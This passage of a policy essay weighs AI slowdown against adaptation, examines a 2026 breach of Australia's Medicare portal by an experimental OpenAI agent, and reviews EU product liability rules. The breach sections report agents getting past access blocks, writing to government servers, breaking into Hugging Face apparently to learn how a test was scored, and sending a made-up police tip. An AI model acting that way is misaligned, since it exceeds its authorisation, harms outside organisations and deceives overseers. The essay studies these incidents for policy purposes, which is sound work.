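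Alexander replies that Plan A would still bring rapid progress, with cures for cancer by 2035, because AI could keep improving until it matched the best human experts. That forecast depends on the same assumptions about fast progress that make the plan seem necessary. He also accepts that a delay can be too long, because AI might help prevent nuclear war or pandemics.

### Whether planning for growth makes it more likely

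A government that prepares for rapid AI progress may make a slowdown harder to achieve. If officials describe progress as inevitable, fewer people will work on stopping it. Successful defences could also make voters less likely to demand a slowdown, because AI would do less harm.

Expectations matter most when each country would slow down if the other did. Suppose a country values a joint slowdown at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. If it thinks the other will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down has an expected value of 4*q*, and racing has an expected value of 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* + 2. It should slow down only if *q* is more than two-thirds. If talk of an inevitable race lowers its estimate of *q* from 70% to 60%, it will race, and the other country may race for the same reason.

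If racing alone is instead worth 5, the country does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do, so more hopeful talk won't help. The two countries then need an agreement that makes cheating unprofitable, which is the purpose of the inspections and threats in Plan A.

Governments do not always describe AI development as a race. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. But diplomats choose such words carefully, and the United States restricted chip exports to China during the same years. The documents show that governments can agree on how to describe AI, but not that they would give up an advantage.

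Plans for adapting to AI probably contribute little to its growth. Companies build larger models because they expect to earn money from them or fear falling behind, and they would do so even if no hospital had backup systems. A forecast of AI growth is more likely to be self-fulfilling when a government uses it to justify joining the race. Planners can avoid adding to this risk by writing "if AI keeps improving" and by including a future in which governments slow AI development.

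A detailed plan may also make a slowdown seem more achievable. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi), Mowshowitz answers the objection that it will never happen with "Not with that attitude", and tells critics to find an alternative. His reply doesn't show that the plan would work, but politicians in a crisis often choose from proposals that already exist, and Alexander hopes Plan A will be one of them.

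### Why a slowdown still needs adaptation

If every company stopped improving its models tomorrow, criminals would keep the open-weight models they already have. Developers not covered by the agreement could also continue to reproduce existing capabilities more cheaply. In the example of the three defences, a society with a backlog of six would need another four years to clear it, even if AI created no new dangers in that time.

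Plan A would spread some capabilities faster than a race might, because it shares research and gives the whole world access to models below the ceiling. AI would also take most office jobs in the 2030s under the plan, which is why it includes payments to citizens. Amodei's proposals are milder, and he said in September that progress under them would "still seem fast". The second half of Anthropic's June framework is about protecting society against biological and cyber attacks.

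Burnham is combining the two approaches in Britain. Along with the Manchester Compact, his government announced another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Britain would need these defences even if the G20 reached no agreement.

A shared ceiling like the one in Plan A could make adaptation easier to plan. Hospitals and ministries would know when stronger models were due and could work back from that date, much as the Thames planners do. Governments could also tie each increase to society's readiness. For example, they could raise the ceiling for cyber capabilities only after hospitals had replaced their most vulnerable systems. They would also have to set a final date for each increase, because otherwise a country could delay it by leaving its hospitals unprotected.

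## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Australia then faced the question of whether slowing AI development or adapting to it would have prevented the break-in. Slowing development restrains the companies that build AI, while adaptation protects everyone else from the AI that already exists. Better-protected websites won't make OpenAI more careful, but they are still needed because rules for OpenAI won't stop intruders built by others.

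### What happened

In June 2026 the agent was researching how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that when the agent couldn't get some of the data, it entered an old portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal belongs to Services Australia, which administers Medicare. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the agent found a way around access blocks on 18 June, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The government believes the agent saw no personal information.

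OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing what its models had done in training. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public address that researchers use to report security flaws. Services Australia informed the Australian Cyber Security Centre on 15 September. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the breach should not have happened and that the company's response had not been good enough.

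By then the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) had begun a rapid review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* puts the duties of AI companies and the adequacy of the law under separate headings from the strength of the government's own networks. This structure is sensible because the reviewers can't stop once they have found one party to blame.

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. He withheld the report itself and suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Outsiders therefore know much about what OpenAI did wrong but little about what the reviewers thought of the government's systems. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections". Pearlman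 (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, wrote that the breach had exposed a series of gaps in those protections. Services Australia took part in the review of its own portal, which is another reason to publish the findings.

### Where the 89 days went

The Cyber Security Centre learned of the breach 89 days after it happened.

| Period | Length | Who could have shortened it |
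|---|---|---|
| Breach to discovery | 54 days | OpenAI by monitoring its agent, or Services Australia by monitoring its portal |
| Discovery to email | 30 days | OpenAI |
| Email to Cyber Security Centre | 5 days | The Australian government |

New York's new law gives AI companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Under a similar Australian rule, with the clock starting at discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by 14 August, 57 days after the breach. That would have cut only about a third of OpenAI's delay, and faster detection would have cut more.

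Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. If OpenAI's own account is accurate, the company could have avoided most of the 84-day delay before the email with measures it introduced within weeks.

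*EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, also points out that security practices for the problem already exist, though it may feel new because AI is involved.

### What the review recommended

The table sorts the main recommendations that EconoTimes and Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) describe.

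| Change the developer's behaviour | Protect the exposed systems | Do both |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties for the worst breaches of AI rules | AI training for agency staff | Compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a set time |
| An offence of failing to prevent an AI model's harmful conduct | Stronger basic cyber defences | Legal protection for people who report incidents and near misses |
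| Encouragement for AI companies to do research and safety work in Australia | Fewer government systems that anyone can reach from the internet | More capacity for the AI Safety Institute to research and test models |
| | Crisis plans that take AI into account | |

Compulsory reporting gives companies more reason to look for incidents and lets victims close the gap sooner. The AI Safety Institute's tests could show developers what to fix and agencies what to expect.

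Much of the wording is cautious. The reviewers want the government to "consider" compulsory reporting, but they set no start date for it. They want officials to explore the new offence rather than draft it. But officials in charge of national crisis plans have until the end of 2026 to report how AI could affect the hazards in those plans.

Albanese went further than the recommendations by promising a law with a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to keep security controls at every stage of development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks, and follow updated standards as the technology changes. In September a minister wanted to introduce the legislation before the end of the year, but by November the government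 planned to introduce it in 2027.

The duty to follow updated standards is meant to keep the law effective as AI improves, so legislators don't have to predict what AI will be able to do. The law would also apply during development, which is essential here because OpenAI never released the model that entered the portal. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Brennan Center for Justice), Toh (2026) argues that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

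But the government plans to cover only companies that wish to operate in Australia and have models "at the cutting edge of current technological capability". An agent can reach an Australian website even if its developer has no customers in Australia. The law would also leave out developers just behind the cutting edge, although the portal would be just as exposed to their agents.

### Whether a more careful developer would have prevented it

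The agent's attempt to get around the access blocks may reflect a weakness of present AI agents more than a failing specific to OpenAI, and a careful developer might have trained an agent with the same fault. OpenAI says it did not authorise the agent's actions, and nobody has yet shown how to make agents reliably stay within their instructions. OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled in September.

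The government was responsible for the portal's weakness, but a careful developer would still have had several chances to stop the agent. OpenAI ran it without the full safeguards of its public products, gave it access to the live internet, and took almost eight weeks to notice what it had done.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the hearing that the company had examined hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian websites. This is weak evidence that developers other than OpenAI had avoided the problem, because it comes from one company's search of its own records. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a made-up tip to the police in Philadelphia.

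### Similar incidents at other companies

The best-known incident of the year began in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests since April.

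TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. The author suspects the true number is above 80. Slow detection was not unique to OpenAI, since Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model.

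Incidents at four companies seem to suggest that the technology is to blame. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of such an incident in a year if its own carelessness is the only cause, and an 80% chance if the technology makes the incident likely whoever runs it. The chance that all four companies have one is then 0.2^4, or 0.16%, if carelessness is the cause, and 0.8^4, or 41%, if the technology is. Four incidents would favour the technology explanation by a factor of 256.

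This calculation assumes that the companies fail independently. If all four had used the same testing contractor, and a mistake by the contractor had a 20% chance of causing all four incidents, the technology would be only about twice as good an explanation. Such mistakes are a real possibility. In Anthropic's tests, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the machines connected to the live internet. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, so they may have treated real organisations as part of the exercise. But a contractor's mistake doesn't explain the Medicare breach, because that agent was doing research on the internet, not taking a hacking test.

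Missing safeguards are another possible explanation, because testers often switch them off. Competition may also have made all the companies careless at once. Former employees told a British parliamentary committee about commercial pressures in the industry, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. If competition did make the companies careless, many similar incidents would still be due to conduct, but across the whole industry.

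The timing of the disclosures is also weak evidence that agents are behaving worse. Companies searched their records after the Hugging Face attack, so the number of known cases would have risen even if agents' behavior had not worsened.

An inquiry could test these explanations with a closed copy of the Medicare portal. It could give several companies' agents the same research task, with and without their usual safeguards, and count how often they break in. If only OpenAI's agent broke in, the inquiry should look at how OpenAI trained it. If all the agents broke in without safeguards and none did with them, the main cause would be the decision to run an agent without safeguards. That result would also be a warning about open-weight models. If the agents broke in even with safeguards, a more careful developer would have needed to keep its agent off the live internet or watch it closely enough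 to stop it in time.

### What would remain if OpenAI disappeared

If OpenAI closed, fewer agents in training would end up in government websites, because only a few companies run such agents in large numbers. The portal would still be exposed to anyone else who used AI to look for a way in.

In October, security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and Australian officials had to take down several government websites and patch them urgently. Foreign governments' hackers already use AI to find weaknesses faster and attack on a larger scale, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, as reported in The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (2026). These hackers don't need OpenAI's cooperation. The agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80%, though some of the rise may reflect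 a busier agency.

The flaws are also harder to keep secret. Anthropic wrote in November that a bug one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another". It is therefore giving software makers 30 days, down from 90, before it publishes a serious flaw, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will move to 30 days by January 2028. Both teams have concluded that they can't rely on a flaw staying private for months.

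Officials disagree about how much faster attackers have become. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time from discovering a flaw to exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. His own department's advice to agencies describes a fall from days to hours. The starting points are so far apart that the two comparisons probably measure different things, so Burke's is a poor basis for estimating a trend. The end points are closer, and if attackers need only hours, an agency that patches its systems once a month is already too slow.

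### Remedies that work when a developer is careless

Services Australia could have published the same statistics as plain files on a separate server, with no connection to its internal systems. This would have stopped OpenAI's agent, and it would also stop a criminal with an open-weight model. The public would still get the data.

The government had already given its agencies similar advice. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* warned them that frontier AI increases the danger from old systems, known flaws and poor security habits. The advisory is mandatory, and iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that it tells agencies they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected. Services Australia had also agreed to all ten recommendations from the national auditor, ANAO, about its handling of cyber incidents.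 In late September the government ordered departments to review their outdated systems urgently, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The main problem was therefore carrying out the advice, which new recommendations won't fix without money and deadlines.

Agencies also need their own way to detect intruders. Services Australia apparently learned of the breach from OpenAI, and a less careful developer might never have looked or might have kept quiet. The TechRadar article recommends that organisations keep records of what agents do in their systems, stored where the agents can't alter them. American agencies published guidance on incidents with AI agents in October, but they wrote it mainly for the organisations that train and test such agents, rather than for the victims.

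Such records would also make a reporting law work better. If a company faces a $10 million fine for hiding a breach and thinks it has a 5% chance of being caught, hiding the breach has an expected cost of $500,000. A company that cares only about money will then report the breach only if reporting costs less than that. If the victims' records raise the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected cost of hiding rises to $5 million. The government could also lower the cost of reporting, and the reviewers suggested protections modelled on the existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with information that organisations share about a cyber incident. But if the protections are too generous, a company could report every breach promptly and never become more careful.

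OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches, and acknowledged that notification is currently voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The duty matters more for companies that would not otherwise report, but it does nothing about criminals, who won't report themselves.

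The "failure to prevent" offence has similar limits. It would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that does harm, if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. It could make OpenAI more careful, because OpenAI has customers, staff and a reputation to lose, but it would be hard to enforce against a small foreign developer with no business in Australia. Prosecutors would also have to decide who is responsible if someone downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and lets it run unchecked.

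British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee have noticed the same gap. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, they call for controls on training and internal use, compulsory incident reports, and a power to stop unsafe development. They separately list safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models.

### Two mistakes about AI companies

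A company's motives for talking about its AI models don't determine what the models can do. Some distrust is reasonable, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, but some people distrust AI companies so much that they dismiss whatever the companies say about their models. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was admitting to an embarrassing failure, and Services Australia confirmed that the agent had written files to its server. A hospital director who dismisses such reports as marketing may leave an old system online, which puts the hospital at risk even if she is right about the company's motives.

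A company's claim is more credible if someone outside the company has seen the evidence. Victims' records, government tests and reports from competitors' customers deserve more weight than a press release. Companies also sometimes understate what their models can do, so people who distrust a claim should seek more tests rather than assume the model is less capable than the company says.

The companies are still responsible for their choices, even if somebody else would soon have built the same thing. OpenAI could have monitored the same model better, and nobody else made it wait 30 days before telling Australia. Timing also matters even if the technology is inevitable, because a few more months can allow defenders to repair thousands of flaws.

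People who blame only bad companies tend to want penalties and may neglect the old portals, while people who blame only unstoppable technology tend to fund better defences and excuse careless developers. The Australian government avoided both mistakes, at least in its recommendations, which address OpenAI's conduct and the government's own systems.

### Judging companies under existing law

Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, argued in a 2023 New York Times essay that new technology doesn't exempt a company from existing law. Laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair competition apply whether or not a company uses AI. The commission, for example, considers a practice unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A regulator can apply this test without proving that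 the company intended harm or predicting how capable the next model will be.

This approach has a good chance of staying valid as AI improves, because courts judge what a company did with the knowledge and tools it had. The proposed Australian offence works similarly. "Reasonable steps" in 2026 might include the real-time monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the breach, and by 2030 a court could expect more.

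In Australia, nobody has tested how far existing law applies. The Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no criminal investigation. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law, but no court has decided that, and Albanese avoided the question. Khan's argument suggests that the government should at least have tried to use existing law before concluding that it needed a new offence.

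The main difficulty is that hacking laws usually concern a person who knows the access is unauthorised. Here, the agent chose the action and its developer found out weeks later. Burke seemed to have this gap in mind when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Penalties may also be too small to matter. AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough.

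Existing law also mostly acts after the harm, and it needs a defendant. It can decide whether OpenAI was negligent, but it won't protect a portal from an attacker whom nobody can identify. (Who should pay for the damage in such cases is a separate problem.)

### Whether technology exists apart from the companies

Some critics would reject the attempt to separate conduct from technology. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that the design of a technology can settle political questions. On this view, "what AI does" always means what particular companies have built. OpenAI chose to train agents that work alone for long periods and keep trying when something blocks them. A company with other aims might have built agents that stop and ask. Khan similarly regarded social media's business models as the result of policy choices, not as inevitable.

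They are right about how technologies begin, and governments should remember this when a company describes its plans as unstoppable progress. It is also a reason to regulate how companies train their agents as well as what the agents do afterwards.

But once a company has published a model's weights, people can keep using the model even if the company changes its policy or goes bankrupt. Other developers can also learn from a published method and train their own version. Publishing the weights was somebody's decision, as the critics can point out, but a minister who has to protect a hospital next year can't reverse it. The separation is therefore most useful for capabilities that have already spread and least useful for models that one company still controls.

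### Scoring companies on resilience

A score for AI companies' contributions to resilience would measure what they do to help others defend themselves, whereas ratings of these companies usually concern the safety of their own models. The score could include how quickly a company tells victims about an incident, how many of the flaws found by its models it helps to fix, how much access it gives independent testers, and whether it supports defenders who can't pay, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software.

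OpenAI would score badly on the first of these for the Medicare breach, because 30 days passed between the discovery and the email. It would score much better for the New South Wales breach. The score would also be useful to people who distrust the companies, provided victims and testers supplied the figures.

Scoring must not punish companies for reporting incidents honestly. A company that reports ten incidents, each within two days, may be more careless than one that reports a single incident after three months, or it may be looking harder. Scoring companies on the number of reports would encourage them to look less. It would be better to score the speed and completeness of each report and count the damage separately, so that a company can't offset breaking into a hospital by donating security software to it.

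## Europe's product liability rules and compensation without fault

A resilience score might make an AI company more careful, but it doesn't compensate people the company's systems have already harmed. The law can deal with their losses in three ways. Under negligence, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. A compensation fund pays injured people without finding anyone liable, usually with money from an industry or from taxpayers.

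None of these needs a forecast of AI progress or a capability threshold. They differ in how they treat harm that care could not have prevented.

| | Negligence | Strict liability | Compensation fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim has to prove | Carelessness, harm and its cause | Harm and its cause, plus a defect if the case concerns a product | That the fund covers this kind of harm |
| Who bears the cost of unavoidable accidents | The victims | The company | Everyone who pays into the fund |
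| Companies' reason to take care | They pay for careless accidents | They pay for all accidents | Little, unless careless companies pay more |

### What a careful developer leaves with the victims

Suppose a precaution costs €2 million and cuts the chance of a €200 million loss from 3% to 1%. It reduces the expected loss by €4 million, from €6 million to €2 million. A court that weighs costs against benefits in this way would find a developer negligent for omitting it. If the developer takes the precaution and the accident happens anyway, the victims bear the whole €200 million. Negligence law therefore leaves them with the remaining expected loss of €2 million.

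If AI becomes more capable and the possible loss grows to €1 billion, the remaining 1% chance of that loss amounts to an expected loss of €10 million. Suppose a second precaution costs €5 million and would cut the chance to 0.2%, reducing the expected loss by €8 million. Under negligence, the developer has a legal reason to take it only if a court is likely to recognise it as part of reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer itself saves the €8 million, so it has a reason to take the precaution even if no judge knows about it.

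Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, uses this difference to argue that American courts should apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they already do to activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains even if everyone takes reasonable care. Judges and juries would then not need to understand the latest research to decide what a careful AI company would have done. Porcaro would also let victims claim the full amount from either the company that hosts a model or the one that uses it.

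### What the European directive covers

The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. In 2024 it replaced the old rules with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new ones.

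A manufacturer has to pay for damage caused by a defect even if it was careful. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer. The manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes injured people, and national law can't cap the amount.

The directive covers only some kinds of loss. Individuals can claim, but companies and public bodies cannot. Claims can cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and destroyed data, but not property used only for work or data used for work. A patient could claim if a hospital's defective AI system injured her, but the hospital could not claim for its own ruined equipment. The directive does not cover discrimination or financial loss by themselves. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring system therefore has to rely on other laws. Nor would the directive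 make a bank repay money that customers lost because of its AI agent, although ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with the approach of the American bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear such losses.

A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into commercial use. OpenAI had not released the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. If a similar agent injured someone in Europe while still in training, the victim would probably get no compensation under the directive.

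### What a claimant has to prove

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. With AI, the company usually holds most of the evidence, so the European Union has made proof easier in several steps.

Suppose an AI system recommends a dangerous dose of insulin and a patient is injured. If her evidence makes her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant records while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the system was defective. It also presumes a defect if the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that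 kind of damage.

The company may instead hand over thousands of pages that explain very little. If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

These rules suit AI that even its developers don't fully understand, because complexity now gives the company less protection from liability. Keeping poor records may also hurt a developer's case, since a court presumes a defect if the product lacks a logging function that the law requires.

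### Products that change after sale

Manufacturers of ordinary products are mainly responsible for a product's condition when it leaves the factory. But AI companies can change a product every week after selling it, and some systems keep learning from use. Under the directive, a product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The company is therefore liable for defects that come from its later updates or from the system's own learning. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for harm from that behaviour.

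Software makers can also be liable for failing to provide security updates. A program that was reasonably secure in 2026 may be easy to break into in 2028, when attackers have better AI. If its maker could have supplied the necessary update and didn't, it can't defend itself by arguing that the problem arose after the sale. It doesn't owe less because a criminal exploited the flaw, but a court can reduce the compensation if the victim carelessly failed to install an update. These rules give software makers a reason to keep updating their products as attackers' AI improves.

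The safety people are entitled to expect can rise as technology improves, as can the "reasonable steps" in Australia's proposed offence, although a better product on the market doesn't by itself make an older one defective. Courts will need time to work out what this standard means for AI, and until then companies and victims will often have to guess.

### When nobody could have found the defect

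A company can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a company can't defend itself by saying it hadn't read the relevant research.

The defence also depends on what people learn while the company still controls the product. Suppose a company releases a model in January, researchers publish a way to detect a dangerous fault in June, and the fault injures someone in September. If the company could still update the model, it should not be able to rely on what people knew in January.

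How much the defence protects AI companies will depend on how precisely courts define the defect. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (Eversheds Sutherland, 2026) says the test is specific to the product and the defect in question. So although everyone in the industry knows that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, a company might argue that nobody could have found the particular fault in its product. If courts often accept that argument, victims will bear the losses from the surprising failures that more capable AI may bring, much as they do under negligence.

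Countries can exclude the defence for specific categories of product if they can justify this in the public interest. A government could do so for autonomous AI agents, for example.

### How far countries have got

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland counted only two that had finished, Hungary and Croatia. Another 12 had started, and the remaining 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress.

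People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. If a government is late, someone injured by new AI software may have to rely on the old product rules, although courts should interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will also differ, even though the directive is meant to make them the same. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for difficulty of proof, so victims there should benefit from a presumption more easily. The European Commission must evaluate the directive by December 2030 and every five years after that. This slow schedule matters less than it would for a compute threshold, because courts can adapt the standard between evaluations.

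### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, for claims in which the victim would still have had to prove fault. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains that courts could have presumed that a proven fault caused the damage, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. This could have helped people with claims outside the product rules, such as victims of discrimination. The proposal was milder than what Parliament had asked for in 2020, which was strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems.

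The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and formally did so that October. Its official reason was that it foresaw no agreement, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU. She may be right, but national rules on fault already differ, and the withdrawal left those differences in place.

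American pressure may also have played a part. The February announcement followed a summit in Paris at which Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation. But Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May 2025 Parliament's consumer protection committee called such a directive premature and unnecessary.

The incidents with AI agents in 2026 revived the debate. In September four members of the European Parliament called for an AI Liability Act, partly because existing rules don't fully cover training and testing, according to Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*. One of them, the German conservative Axel Voss, had led Parliament's work on the withdrawn proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) noted that Virkkunen insisted in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with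 autonomous agents. But the Commission's fines under that act don't compensate victims.

American law is also unsettled. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. In October a House Democrat published a draft bill that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026). The White House ordered the leading AI companies to disclose incidents with rogue agents and help the affected organisations repair the damage.

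### The case against strict liability

The technology industry objected to the product directive while legislators were negotiating it. Axios' *Next up for AI in the EU* (2023) quotes one trade association, CCIA Europe, on the cost of insuring software and another, ITI, on the risk to European competitiveness. Insurance is a particular problem for small developers. If the cheapest suitable policy costs €500,000 a year, it takes 10% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is €5 million, but 0.005% if it is €10 billion.

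The directive gives some relief to small firms whose software is built into a larger company's product. The two companies can agree that the larger one won't reclaim compensation from the smaller one. Injured people can still claim from either. This doesn't help a small firm that sells directly to consumers, because consumers can't sign away their rights.

Strict liability can also keep useful products off the market. Suppose a model would earn its developer €7 million, give users €20 million in benefits they don't pay for, and cause an expected €10 million of harm to other people that no precaution can prevent. Society would gain €17 million from the release, but a developer that has to pay for the harm expects to lose €3 million and may cancel the release. If the benefits users don't pay for are only €1 million, society would lose €2 million, and a developer liable only for negligence would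 release the model anyway. Strict liability works better when a developer can charge for most of the good its model does.

In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026), Kahn warns that strict liability could also curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A company that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do the work itself so that it can control how people use the model.

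The European Parliament debated these questions in October. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said the AI Act already provided a full set of rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, also quotes the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." She is right that a new product can injure people as badly as an old one, but a charger has one purpose, while millions of people use the same AI model for things its developer never planned. The directive partly allows for this by having courts consider how a company could reasonably have expected people to use its product.

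Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a narrower liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. This would spare most small developers, but it would cover any small company that later reproduced the capability, and that company might not have the money to pay.

The industry's warnings about innovation date from before the new directive applied, so they are forecasts. The Commission's first evaluation must cover the directive's costs and benefits and whether companies can get insurance. If small firms can't get it, countries will have a good reason to share the cost more widely.

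### When no company can pay

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model is therefore exempt, but a company that builds that model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects. Courts may have to decide whether a large developer that gives away model weights to attract customers is acting commercially, and whether its licence is free enough to count as open source.

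Neither answer helps much if a criminal removes a model's safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital. The criminal is unlikely to pay, even if the police find him. Making the original publisher liable for everything people do with its model would give victims someone to sue, but few developers would then publish weights.

A commercial developer may not have enough money either. Character.ai, a chatbot company, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has assets of €300 million and faces a 1% chance of causing a €1 billion loss. It can't pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is €3 million instead of €10 million. The second precaution costs €5 million and reduces society's expected loss by €8 million, but it reduces this developer's expected payment by only €2.4 million, so the developer will skip it even under strict liability.

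Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that had to cover the full €1 billion would charge about €8 million less if the developer took the precaution. But the insurer must be able to check the developer's work and estimate the risk, which is difficult when each new model can do things the last one couldn't. Insurers couldn't cover very large losses either, and Amodei estimates that faulty agents could soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

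Some victims will never be able to show which model harmed them. If attackers could have used any of five models, the directive's presumptions can help link a defect to the damage, but they don't establish which company's model was used. This problem will probably become more common as more developers reach the same capability. If victims can identify the product in only a quarter of cases, a developer whose expected harm is €10 million can expect to pay €2.5 million.

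### Vaccine compensation and nuclear pools

Since the late 1980s, the United States has compensated people injured by vaccines from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If someone's injury matches the table, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. Applicants don't have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless. In return, manufacturers get considerable protection from lawsuits, which had threatened the supply of vaccines.

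The United States instead pools liability for nuclear accidents among reactor operators. Each operator must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every operator in the country pays a share of the rest, up to a limit. Congress must decide how to handle any loss above that limit. The EU's product liability directive also treats nuclear accidents separately, leaving them to international agreements where these apply.

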